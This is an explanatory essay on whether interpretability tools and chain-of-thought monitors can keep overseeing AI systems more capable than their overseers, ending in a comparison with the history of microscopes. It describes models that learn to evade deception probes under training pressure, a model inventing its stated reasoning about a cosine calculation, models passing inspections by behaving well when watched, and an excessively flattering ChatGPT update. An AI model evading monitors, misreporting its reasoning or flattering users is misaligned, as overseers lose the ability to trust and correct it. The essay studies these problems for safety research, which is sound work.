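# Can interpretability tools keep pace with AI systems more capable than their overseers?

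## What interpretability tools read, and when a system exceeds its overseers

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI system between its input and its output. Nearly all the systems it deals with are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions that acquire their abilities through training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers design the training but mostly do not know what the network ends up computing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this the interpretability gap, meaning the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

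Mechanistic interpretability, the branch most relevant to the safety debate, tries to work out a network's internal computations piece by piece. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success, under which people understand a network when they can use what they know of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

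Safety is one goal of interpretability research. An overseer is the person, team or trusted AI system responsible for judging whether another AI system is safe. Overseers can test how a system behaves, but tests cover only the situations someone thought to try, and a system may pass them for reasons that stop applying once people rely on it. Examining the system's internals could provide a second source of evidence. The dispute is over whether that evidence will still be available once a system becomes more capable than its overseers, and judging it requires some understanding of what interpretability tools read.

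### Weights and activations

A neural network consists of layers of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, often ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, strengthening connections that lead to right answers and weakening those that lead to wrong ones. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations still change with every input.

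A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it carries a long list of activations from layer to layer, and every layer adds its own contribution. Many tools read that running total at some point along the way.

Olah (2023), one of the field's pioneers, compares neural networks to ordinary software in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. The weights are like a compiled program, which a machine can run but people can hardly read, and the activations are like the program's state while it runs. Unlike ordinary software, a neural network never had source code written by a programmer. Olah describes the field's aim as recovering something like that missing source code, and he suspects this is harder than reverse engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, with no prior knowledge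 of it.

Interpretability researchers have plenty of data. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that neuroscientists can spend five years looking at a handful of neurons in a mouse, whereas a computer scientist can look at billions of signals in an artificial network within minutes. The difficulty is working out what the signals mean. Suppose a log records that a neuron produced the value 4.7 on the word "bank". Although the number is exact, nobody can tell from it whether the neuron has to do with money, rivers or the ends of sentences.

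### From neurons to features

Sometimes a network's internal structure is easy to understand. In the image-recognition network InceptionV1, Olah and his colleagues found neurons that respond to curves, and a car detector whose weights connect it to detectors for windows in the upper part of an image region and wheels in the lower part. Once people know what the neurons at both ends of a connection respond to, they can use the weights to see how the network combines simpler features into more complex ones.

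Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and in language models, neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare. The same is true in brains: Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Researchers have therefore moved from studying single neurons to studying features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that each stand for one concept. If two activations are coordinates on a map, a feature is a compass bearing, and the distance travelled along it measures how strongly the concept is present.

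Researchers have not settled what counts as a concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as properties of the input that humans understand. They hesitated because AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might use some important chemical structure that no human initially recognises, and they wanted the word "feature" to cover it. Barez and colleagues also allow for concepts without any natural human description, but they reserve "feature" for representations of concepts that humans can interpret, and they observe that most research concentrates on those. The definition matters because researchers who look only for ideas people already have cannot count the ones they miss.

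### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for why a network spreads its concepts across neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with colours.

A network can represent red, green and blue with only two neurons, although using one neuron per colour would leave none for the third. The two activations serve as coordinates on a plane, and the colours are three arrows of equal length, spaced 120 degrees apart. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). The network represents a mixture by scaling each arrow by the amount of that colour and adding the arrows together.

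Reading the mixture back means measuring how far the resulting point lies along each arrow, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. Pure red gives 1 along the red arrow and −1/2 along each of the others. ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, leaving only red.

| Amounts of red, green, blue | The two activations | Reading for red, green, blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
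| 1, 1, 0 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1/3, 0, 0 | (1/3, 0) | 1/3, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2/3, 2/3 | (1/3, 0) | 1/3, 0, 0 |

The reading is perfect when only one colour is present. When red and green are present in equal amounts, it shows the right two colours at half strength. When all three colours are present in full, the arrows cancel, so white produces the same activations as no colour. The dark red and salmon pink in the last two rows also produce identical activations, so no tool could tell them apart from those two numbers alone. As long as no more than two colours are ever present together, each point on the page belongs to exactly one mixture. The scheme relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once.

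Networks can learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon. Packing features this way causes interference, because one active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. Larger networks can fit in far more features with little interference, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

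Ivanitskiy and colleagues give limits on how many active features a simple readout can identify in an idealised model where every feature is either on or off. With *d* neurons and well-spaced feature directions, the readout can identify any set of up to on the order of √*d* active features. If the active features are random, the limit rises to roughly *d*/log *n*, where *n* is the total number of features.

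None of this proves that large language models work the same way. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for those models, and that neurons with several meanings can arise even in a network that has more neurons than it needs. Sharkey and colleagues add that some models represent certain concepts in ways that no single direction captures. Still, the colour example shows why a complete record of activations is not enough to interpret them. An overseer who had the two activations but didn't know the three arrows would not even know that there were three colours. In 2023, Olah called superposition the field's central challenge because, until researchers can untangle it, models might suddenly behave in ways that nobody knew were possible.

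### What goes into each tool and what comes out

Bau divides interpretability into finding what information a network's activations hold and finding which of that information the network uses. Probes and sparse autoencoders mostly do the first.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Its builders collect activations from labeled examples, such as true and false statements, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe can then score new activations for that property. Probes take little compute to run, but someone has to choose the property and find good examples first. A high score shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the network may not use it.

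A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, each with a strength, drawn from a large learned dictionary. It does not need a property to be named in advance. In the colour example, a probe for green needs labelled greens, whereas a sparse autoencoder would train on thousands of unlabelled points and, if training succeeded, find the three arrows. People or AI models then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. These labels are guesses, and researchers still need to test how faithfully the dictionary represents the original network.

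Circuit tracing tries to show how a model computes its answer. A circuit is a set of connected features or units that together carry out an identifiable computation. For a single prompt, the method produces a graph of features, with arrows showing how they influence one another and the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a well-known example from Claude, the company's family of models. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, the model activated features for Dallas being in Texas, then connected them to features for Austin being the capital of Texas. The graph is only a partial account, as Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) acknowledges. Some versions of the method replace parts of the network with a more readable stand-in, which can differ from the original.

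Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, or removing one, at a chosen strength while the model runs. It can be used to control a model or to test a reading of its activations. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step. In a similar experiment with a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the line that would end in that word. When the researchers removed those features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

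The last kind of tool is the monitor, which is a person, probe or AI model that checks another system's reasoning or actions as they happen. Many monitors read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts, rather than the model's activations, and return a verdict or a suspicion score. The chain of thought is appealing to monitor because it is already in words, but it is still an output of the network. Bau told Mounk that without pressure towards readability, models mix English with Chinese and other languages, and that familiar words may come to carry information a human reader does not pick up. Anthropic also found a case in which Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but interpretability tools found no evidence of the calculation.

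### Two kinds of microscope

The word "microscope" has two meanings in this debate. Anthropic calls its circuit-tracing work a kind of "AI microscope", meaning an instrument for inspecting a model, in part to check whether it is safe. "Microscope AI" is a proposal for what kind of AI to build. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, described it in a 2019 blog post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. The post is Hubinger's own interpretation of the thinking of Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time.

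The proposal, called microscope AI, starts from a worry about agents, AI systems that take actions in the world. Instead of building an agent, developers would train a model purely to predict data, then look inside it to work out what it had learned. People, or some automated process, would act on the findings. Hubinger gives Google Translate as an illustration. It is ordinarily used to produce translations, but a microscope AI version would let people examine all the knowledge of language implicit in the network. Olah himself thought such systems were unlikely to compete with agents, and he put more hope in auditing, where developers search a model for problems before releasing it.

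Sharkey and colleagues now use the term "microscope AI" for scientific discovery more generally, with examples such as chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters. These successes are relevant to safety, but discovery is easier than oversight. A scientist succeeds by finding one new and useful idea in a network, whereas an overseer who misses a dangerous idea has failed even after finding a hundred harmless ones. The successes therefore show that people can learn some of a superhuman system's concepts, but not whether an inspector would find the ones that matter for safety.

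### More capable at what?

An AI system can be far ahead of its overseers in one field and behind them in another, so there is no single point at which it becomes more capable than they are. Sharkey and colleagues mention a language model one-hundredth the size of GPT-3 (released in 2020) that beats humans at predicting the next token of a text, a skill that endangers no one.

Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence is a more important example. AI systems can do this, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that people cannot do it at all. In chess, AlphaZero developed concepts that even top grandmasters could learn from.

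The same review also reports, however, that leading models that handled both images and text struggled with tasks a four-year-old could easily master, such as learning the causal properties of new objects with simple lights and shapes. That evidence dates from 2023, and newer models may do better, but it shows that a lead in one field is weak evidence of ability in another.

The effect on oversight depends on which field the system is ahead in. If it is ahead in protein chemistry, overseers might be unable to follow its work but still able to notice that it is copying files it should not touch. If it is ahead in persuasion, it could sway any overseer who reads what it writes. Whether a system exceeds its overseers also depends on who counts as the overseer, since a team with good instruments and help from a trusted AI model can follow more of the system's work than one person reading a transcript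 can.

### Scale, concepts and strategy

Being outmatched can defeat an overseer in three separate ways, and much of the argument about interpretability goes wrong by running them together.

The scale problem is that a system contains more than its overseers have time to read, even if they could understand all of it. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. At three hours for every fifty words, a 5,000-word chain of thought would take one person 300 hours, even if the difficulty grew no faster than the length.

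The concept problem is that the system uses ideas its overseers don't have. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a regularity in chemistry that no chemist has noticed. A researcher could then find the right direction in its activations and still have no name for it. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger reports Olah's guess that models' concepts become clearer as the models approach roughly human level, then stay crisp but become alien as the models improve further. Hubinger suspected that this decline in interpretability reflected the limits of a human overseer, and that an overseer with AI assistance might not face it. Both were conjectures about systems that did not exist in 2019.

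The strategic problem is that the system, or the training that shapes it, responds to being read. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe flags deception, the model may keep deceiving but no longer set off the probe. This can happen without any intention to hide, because training favours whatever avoids the penalty. In earlier work that Hubinger quotes, Olah and his co-authors warned that training a model to look right in an interpretability interface could lead the model to fool the interface's users.

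A tool may solve one of these problems and fail on another. A probe can run on every token a model produces, which helps a lot with scale, but it detects only the property its builders named, so it helps little with unfamiliar concepts. A sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody specified, but someone still has to interpret them, and there may be millions. Reading the chain of thought takes far less labour than tracing circuits but is more vulnerable to a system that words its reasoning to pass inspection. Circuit tracing can reveal that a model made up its stated reasoning, as it did with the cosine, but it takes too many hours to use on every answer.

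## Stating the argument that overseers will fall behind

The case against relying on interpretability has five premises, drawn from papers, essays and blog posts by people who disagree about many other things.

1. An advanced system will contain far more than its overseers have time to examine (the scale problem).
2. Some of what it contains, including some that matters for safety, will involve ideas for which its overseers have no equivalent (the concept problem).
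3. The system, or the training that shapes it, will tend to move dangerous computation to where the tools do not read it (the strategic problem).
4. To judge the system safe, overseers must be confident that nothing dangerous lies in whatever they have not read or not understood (a standard of proof, which all three problems make harder to meet).
5. Developers will build such systems before anyone improves the tools enough to overcome the three problems (a forecast).

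The conclusion is that overseers will be unable to establish, by examining the system's internals, that it is safe.

Any one of the premises about scale, concepts and strategy is enough to allow for a danger that nobody detects. A defender of the tools therefore has to answer all three, or else reject the standard of proof or the forecast.

### More than anyone can read

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers something close to a proof of the scale premise. He imagines a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. A complete explanation of a decision would list every fact and every weight, so it would amount to the network itself. A short explanation might name the two facts that counted most, but the other 98 also contributed, and without them the decision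 might have been different.

He backs this up with a result about data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no scheme can give every three-digit string its own shorter code. The same is true for strings of any length. If we represent a decision as a long string and define its explanation as a shorter string that preserves all the information, then some decisions have no explanation.

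The mathematics is right, but it doesn't establish the premise, because it shows that some strings resist compression without showing that trained networks are among them. Yampolskiy also defines an explanation as 100% accurate, and overseers can often manage with a less accurate one. A regulator who wants to know whether an applicant's race swayed the mortgage network can change that entry, rerun the application and compare the answers. She would have to run further tests because a postcode may stand in for race, but she would not need an account of every weight.

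A 2022 blog post, *The limited upside of interpretability*, defends the scale premise without requiring perfect accuracy. It uses an idea from ecology called computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to find out what a system will do is to let it run. Ecologists cannot predict what an invasive species will do to a forest, even though astronomers can calculate the earth's position millions of years ahead. If an advanced AI in its surroundings is like the forest, studying its circuits will not reveal how it behaves in an untested setting.

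A reader commented on the post that some important predictions are much coarser than that. Anyone who knows roughly how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether an AI is still in a test environment, change its result, and see whether the AI starts to misbehave. The commenter thought this scenario was unrealistically optimistic, but irreducibility doesn't rule it out.

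Dmitry Vaintrob's *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* gives a reason why the relevant part might be small. Engineers can judge whether a bridge will stand by analysing its rods and joints, without studying the crystals in the steel, because small-scale events affect the structure only through a few large-scale quantities such as heat and strain. If neural networks have a similar separation between scales, and if deception is a large-scale behaviour, then a tool could check each token against a handful of behaviours with little computation. Vaintrob considers this plausible but does not rate it as more likely than not.

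The other main reply is that researchers have full access to the model. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho of Goodfire argues that they can see every weight and activation and run as many controlled experiments as their computers allow. Goodfire sells interpretability, so Ho profits if he is right. Potts (2025), who works at a university, makes a similar argument in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists haven't given up on organisms, which are neither closed nor deterministic. An overseer can copy a model, rerun it on the same input and edit a single activation to see what changes, which no doctor can do with a patient.

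Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, and wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the book's online supplement, they observe that biochemists understand internal organs far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI, even though biochemists cannot read out the position of every atom. They acknowledge that some of this gap exists because biochemistry is older and better funded. The rest of the gap suggests that measurement was never the main obstacle to understanding AIs.

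The scale premise is hard to deny as a description. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that his company found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. That would put the share of concepts found at around 3%. How much this matters depends on whether answering a given safety question requires knowing the other 97%.

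### Thoughts built from other concepts

Yudkowsky states the concept premise most broadly. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, holds that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use. He wrote that the contents of GPT-3 were very likely alien too, so people would struggle to understand them even if they could see what lay behind the numbers.

Yampolskiy compares the gap between a superintelligence and an adult to the gap between an adult and a small child who asks where babies come from. The child gets a simplified answer or a story about a stork. He adds that any idea requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, since nobody has ever tested so high. IQ scores rank people against one another, so a score that nobody reaches measures nothing definite, but his underlying point does not depend on the number.

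Yampolskiy also grants that understanding something takes less intelligence than creating it. In one of his examples, a chess program might justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in twelve moves. A player who would never have found the sacrifice can still go through the lines and confirm it. Other proofs may be too long for anyone to survey, as he says, but an overseer can sometimes check what it could not have produced.

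Yudkowsky's example of an air conditioner shows the limits of checking a machine one doesn't understand. Someone in the thirteenth century, given the complete design in advance, would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics that nobody then knew. He could confirm that it worked by holding a hand in front of it, but this would not tell him whether the refrigerant was poisonous, and he would not think to ask.

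Olah expected alien concepts to arrive much later than Yudkowsky did. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a graph Olah liked to use, which plots models' interpretability against their strength. The curve starts high, with methods such as linear regression, where each coefficient measures how much one input adds to the answer. It then falls, because middling models lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. The curve rises again as capacity increases, and Hubinger's example is that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image-recognition network. Around human level, the curve falls again and keeps falling, as models replace crisp human concepts with crisp alien ones.

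Researchers could test the curve's predictions. Below human level, individual concepts should become easier to read with each generation of models, even as the number of concepts grows. Above human level, people should start finding features that respond to a definite set of inputs and affect the output in a regular way, yet fit no label anyone can think of. That regularity would distinguish them from features that are merely muddled. If systems overtake people in one subject at a time, readability should decline first in those subjects, while the same model's everyday concepts, such as kitchens and weather, remain easy to read. Hubinger concluded that interpretability would stay useful up to and including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, though perhaps not far beyond.

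On Olah's account, GPT-3 would be confused rather than alien, and findings from later language models tend to support him. Amodei mentions a feature for literal or figurative hedging or hesitation, and another for genres of music that express discontent. Both concepts are subtle and thoroughly human. But they are weak evidence, because people can only label the features they recognise.

Goodfire cites a better test, a finding that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Schools don't teach addition this way, but researchers worked out the method and can explain it in a sentence. This shows that people can understand an unfamiliar method. However, addition is an easy case because researchers already knew the right answers before they studied the models.

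### A diamond, a camera and a predictor

The concept problem can cause trouble even when a child could understand the fact an overseer needs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with an imaginary vault.

The vault holds a diamond, and an AI operates its many sensors and machines. The core of the AI is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI carries out the plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine.

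To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so information about it must be somewhere in the predictor's activations. ARC therefore proposes adding a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about the vault. Overseers would train the reporter on situations simple enough that they could be sure of the answers, and hope it kept answering truthfully in harder ones.

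Two different kinds of reporter would pass that training. Suppose the question is whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, for instance, the translator finds the diamond's position in that record. The human simulator instead predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage.

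| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | A crooked photograph | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage flawlessly | The diamond | No | Yes |

The two differ only on the flawless theft, and overseers cannot label that case correctly in the training data because it would fool them too. If overseers mislabel other cases, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

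Probes have the same problem. When researchers train a deception probe on examples they have labelled, it may learn to detect what they would call deception rather than deception itself. These differ when the researchers would misjudge whether a model is being deceptive, and those are the cases for which people want the probe.

The example also gives the best reason for hope, which is that an overseer needs only a truthful answer to one plain question and doesn't have to share all the system's concepts. Christiano and colleagues note that if the reporter truthfully said the diamond was gone, the overseers would not need to understand how the thief had taken it. Cotra made the same point in the online discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, where she said that the method of the theft may be beyond human understanding as long as people can understand the outcome.

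Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found no training method that guarantees a reporter will translate what the predictor knows. They look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject any method that fails in a single plausible scenario. For example, some proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary more, in the hope of ruling out the human simulator. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could vary its answers without translating anything. It could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the footage.

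The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a method that needs no translation. It involves collecting cases in which the diamond actually stayed put and explaining, from the predictor's internal workings, why it predicts a picture of a diamond. For a new case, overseers would ask whether the same explanation applies. If a thief has substituted a fake, the picture stays the same because someone made the fake to reflect light as the diamond did, and the tool should flag that difference. ARC acknowledged a good chance that such explanations would be impossible to find.

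Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) take the pessimistic side in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An impossibility result holds only under its assumptions, and a method that fails in the worst case may still work on the networks that developers actually train. Christiano and colleagues themselves thought it was not obvious which of the two reporters training would produce. Their argument shows that overseers have no guarantee of getting the translator, but not that they will get the simulator.

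### Training against the detector

Yudkowsky states the strategic premise in *AGI Ruin*: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Penalising the thoughts that a tool flags may leave a model with fewer bad thoughts or with bad thoughts that the tool misses, and developers see the same improvement in both cases.

Some people go further and argue from cryptography that a network could hide a deceptive computation so well that no tool would find it. Vaintrob accepts that this is possible in principle, even for a network about the size of GPT-3, but he distinguishes what a network could contain from what training tends to produce. Most possible computer programs can't be analyzed either, yet engineers can prove things about many of the programs people write. His reply works against deliberate encryption, which training is unlikely to produce, but it is weaker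 against Yudkowsky's mechanism, which doesn't require anything so elaborate.

The obvious precaution is to keep the tools out of training and use them only to inspect the finished model. In auditing, Olah's preferred use of interpretability, developers discard the model and try again if an inspection finds a problem. Hubinger adds the condition that the model must not be actively trying to deceive the tools. Auditing still creates a weaker form of the same pressure, because developers who retrain until a model passes are selecting for models that pass, including any that pass because the tool missed something.

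Amodei would like to examine a model much as a doctor uses an MRI scanner, with a scan, a treatment and another scan to see how the treatment is going. But if developers keep adjusting a model until its scan looks clean, the model might change to suit the scanner, which a tumour does not do. The pressure on a model to change in this way is partly under developers' control, because it depends on how often they use a tool's results to decide what to train next.

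*AGI Ruin* also raises an objection that would apply even if the tools worked perfectly. If they revealed that a medium-strength system was planning to kill people, that discovery would not show anyone how to build a stronger system without such plans. And if one company shelved its model, a competitor could build its own two years later.

Reading a problem inside a model sometimes makes it easy to fix, though the two are different tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a 2024 demonstration by the research lab Transluce, using a small language model that insisted 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of the most active units related to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In dates and verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for both, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the work but remarked that the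 same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

Evidence of danger can change what other people do, including the competitor. Amodei argues that definitive evidence is hard to find because AI systems are opaque, and that this makes it hard to rally support for dealing with the danger.

### What a clean scan proves

Finding a deceptive circuit is good evidence that a model can deceive, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it can't. Sparse autoencoders reproduce activations imperfectly, so they can miss features, and people can mislabel the features they find. Networks also seem to contain many special-case rules and half-learned habits that no simple explanation covers. Sustained deception may be too organised to arise from these, but this is a guess. No one has a verified account of what a large model computes to check explanations against, so no one can say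 whether overseers would need to explain 90% of the computation or 99.99% before the remainder was too small to hide anything serious.

People nevertheless hold interpretability to a higher standard of proof than other methods, since behavioural tests cannot prove an absence either. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, in the near term he would rely on a huge amount of adversarial testing by teams of people and AIs, supported by analyses of the model's activations. Over the longer term he would invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to stop working eventually.

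If a company wants to certify that a model is safe by examining only its internals, the premise about absence applies in full. If interpretability tools are one layer among several, they can miss a good deal and still be useful, as long as the other layers don't miss the same things. That condition would fail if the model recognised that it was being inspected and behaved well for every layer.

### Whether the tools arrive in time

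In an April 2025 essay, Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. But he also writes that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both arrived at their earliest dates, the tools would come about four years after the AI.

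Amodei's essay is a plan for closing that gap. He wants more researchers, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips that might give democracies a lead of one or two years. They could use part of that lead to work on interpretability. His company, Anthropic, also set a nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He thinks partial progress is useful, since each advance lets developers diagnose a few more problems. Amodei has a stake in his forecasts because Anthropic both sells the models and builds the tools.

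Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to where it needs to be, a range so wide that it is better read as pessimism than as a measurement. They argue that each new generation of models is much more complex than the last, so tools improving at the current pace may never catch up. They estimate that in early 2025 about 0.1% as many people worked on interpretability as on making AI more capable. Ho guesses that the world has fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that such a small, young field has had little chance to show what it can do, and that AI agents can now take over some of the labour.

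Even Vaintrob, who set out to rebut the sceptics, calls timing their most important argument. He thinks AGI will very likely arrive before researchers have even crude tools for tracking deception by examining a model's internals, though he also thinks the field is not as far behind as many people think.

The early evidence is inconclusive, as an incident from 2025 shows. In April, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, even though expert testers had felt that something was off. Ho presents the episode as a reason to build interpretability tools, which might have identified what the testers had only sensed. Potts points out that people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, with no known help from interpretability. Though enthusiastic about the field, he wrote in August 2025 that he still had no safety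 success story to point to.

### Impossible, or not reliable enough

Some critics of interpretability argue that no tool can work, while others argue that no tool will be reliable enough in time, though the two claims often sound alike. Yampolskiy comes closest to the first claim, but he limits it to "certain decisions" and to completely accurate explanations, which leaves room for tools that are partial and useful.

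In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky explicitly denies that aligning a superintelligence is impossible. He writes that people could probably build an aligned one in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another part of the book's supplement, he and Soares argue that intelligence is intelligible in principle, although a particular system such as ChatGPT might stay obscure after decades of study. They doubt that people will understand these systems before building dangerous ones. *The limited upside of interpretability* likewise allows that researchers might achieve a detailed understanding with enough time and computing power. Some of the people who build the tools also doubt that they will be reliable, but keep building them as one safeguard among several. Amodei and Ho think the tools can become reliable but are less sure that this will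 happen in time.

The two claims require different evidence. A tool that caught one hidden danger in a system more capable than its overseers would refute the claim that no tool can work, but it would barely affect the claim about reliability, which depends on how many other dangers the tool missed.

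## Testing the comparison with microscopes, germs and ultraviolet light

People can't see bacteria or ultraviolet light unaided, but they have learned a great deal about both by building instruments that make them visible. This history counts against the claim that no tool can work. It is also the basis for an informal argument that tools could help overseers understand a more capable AI system, even though they may be unable to follow it unaided.

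The strongest version of the argument applies to concepts as well as observation. People used crude instruments to get a rough first look, used what they learned to build better ones, and developed concepts that nobody had at the start. What people fail to understand today is therefore a poor guide to what they can eventually find out, and anyone who thinks AI is an exception should explain why.

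Researchers have published the microscope part of this argument. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compares studying neurons and their connections to biologists' study of cells once microscopes made it possible. Eric Ho of Goodfire writes that creating interpretability tools is "like inventing the microscope", but he considers the deeper understanding of biology that followed a greater contribution than the instrument itself.

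### What the lens showed and what it left out

Robert Hooke coined the word "cell" in 1665 after looking at a slice of cork through a microscope, as Science News recounts. In the 1670s Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch draper who made his own lenses, saw tiny creatures moving in lake water and rainwater. Nothing he saw gave him reason to connect them with disease, and doctors went on blaming illness on bad air for most of the next two centuries.

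Poor instruments were part of the trouble. In the chapter *Microscopes* of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes lenses that blurred every point and focused red and blue light in different places. Hardly anyone tried to correct the colours, because Newton had written that it was impossible. The microscope became a toy for English ladies and gentlemen, who bought it with a box of ready-mounted specimens. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of living tissues, refused to have one in his laboratory because he thought people each see obscure images in their own way. His worry was reasonable, since microscopists were still arguing in the 1860s about whether certain globules belonged to living matter, and the instruments turned out to have produced them.

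Some critics thought even a good image would be of little use. Catherine Wilson (1988) describes how a colleague attacked the anatomist Marcello Malpighi, arguing that a better view of surfaces reveals nothing about function. The same complaint applies to a long list of features found inside a language model if nobody knows what the model does with them.

According to Hacking, people discovered few truly memorable facts with a microscope until after 1860. Then chemists produced aniline dyes, which stained transparent tissue and made microbes much easier to see. Germ theory also needed experiments. Louis Pasteur showed in the 1860s that broth stays fresh if microbes from the air cannot reach it. Robert Koch traced anthrax to one bacterium in 1876 and tuberculosis to another in 1882. He grew the bacteria outside the body and injected them into healthy animals, which then developed the disease.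 This showed that the bacteria caused the disease, which images of bacteria in sick animals could not show on their own.

The history of ultraviolet light is much shorter. In 1800 William Herschel found that a thermometer warmed just beyond the red end of the spectrum, where he could see no light. Johann Ritter believed that nature was full of opposites, so he looked for a counterpart beyond the violet. In 1801 he exposed silver chloride, a chemical that darkens in light, to different parts of a spectrum. It darkened fastest just past the violet, where he could see nothing.

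Ritter's chemical produced a dark patch, and physicists spent much of the century working out that visible light and the invisible rays on either side of it are the same kind of wave at different lengths. Still, Ritter had an easier task than Koch, because everyone already had the concept of light and only had to extend it. An overseer who wants to know whether a system is copying files it should not touch is in Ritter's position, because they understand what copying is but can't yet detect it. An overseer who has no idea what to look for is closer to Leeuwenhoek, who could see microbes but had no concept of them as causes of disease.

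### Why people trust a microscope

In a 1981 paper, Hacking concluded that people have good reason to trust what microscopes show, but that little of that reason comes from optical theory. Biologists rightly believed much of what they saw through microscopes before Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 how the instrument forms an image. Physicists later reversed their explanation of how the field emission microscope produced its pictures of molecules, but continued to trust the pictures.

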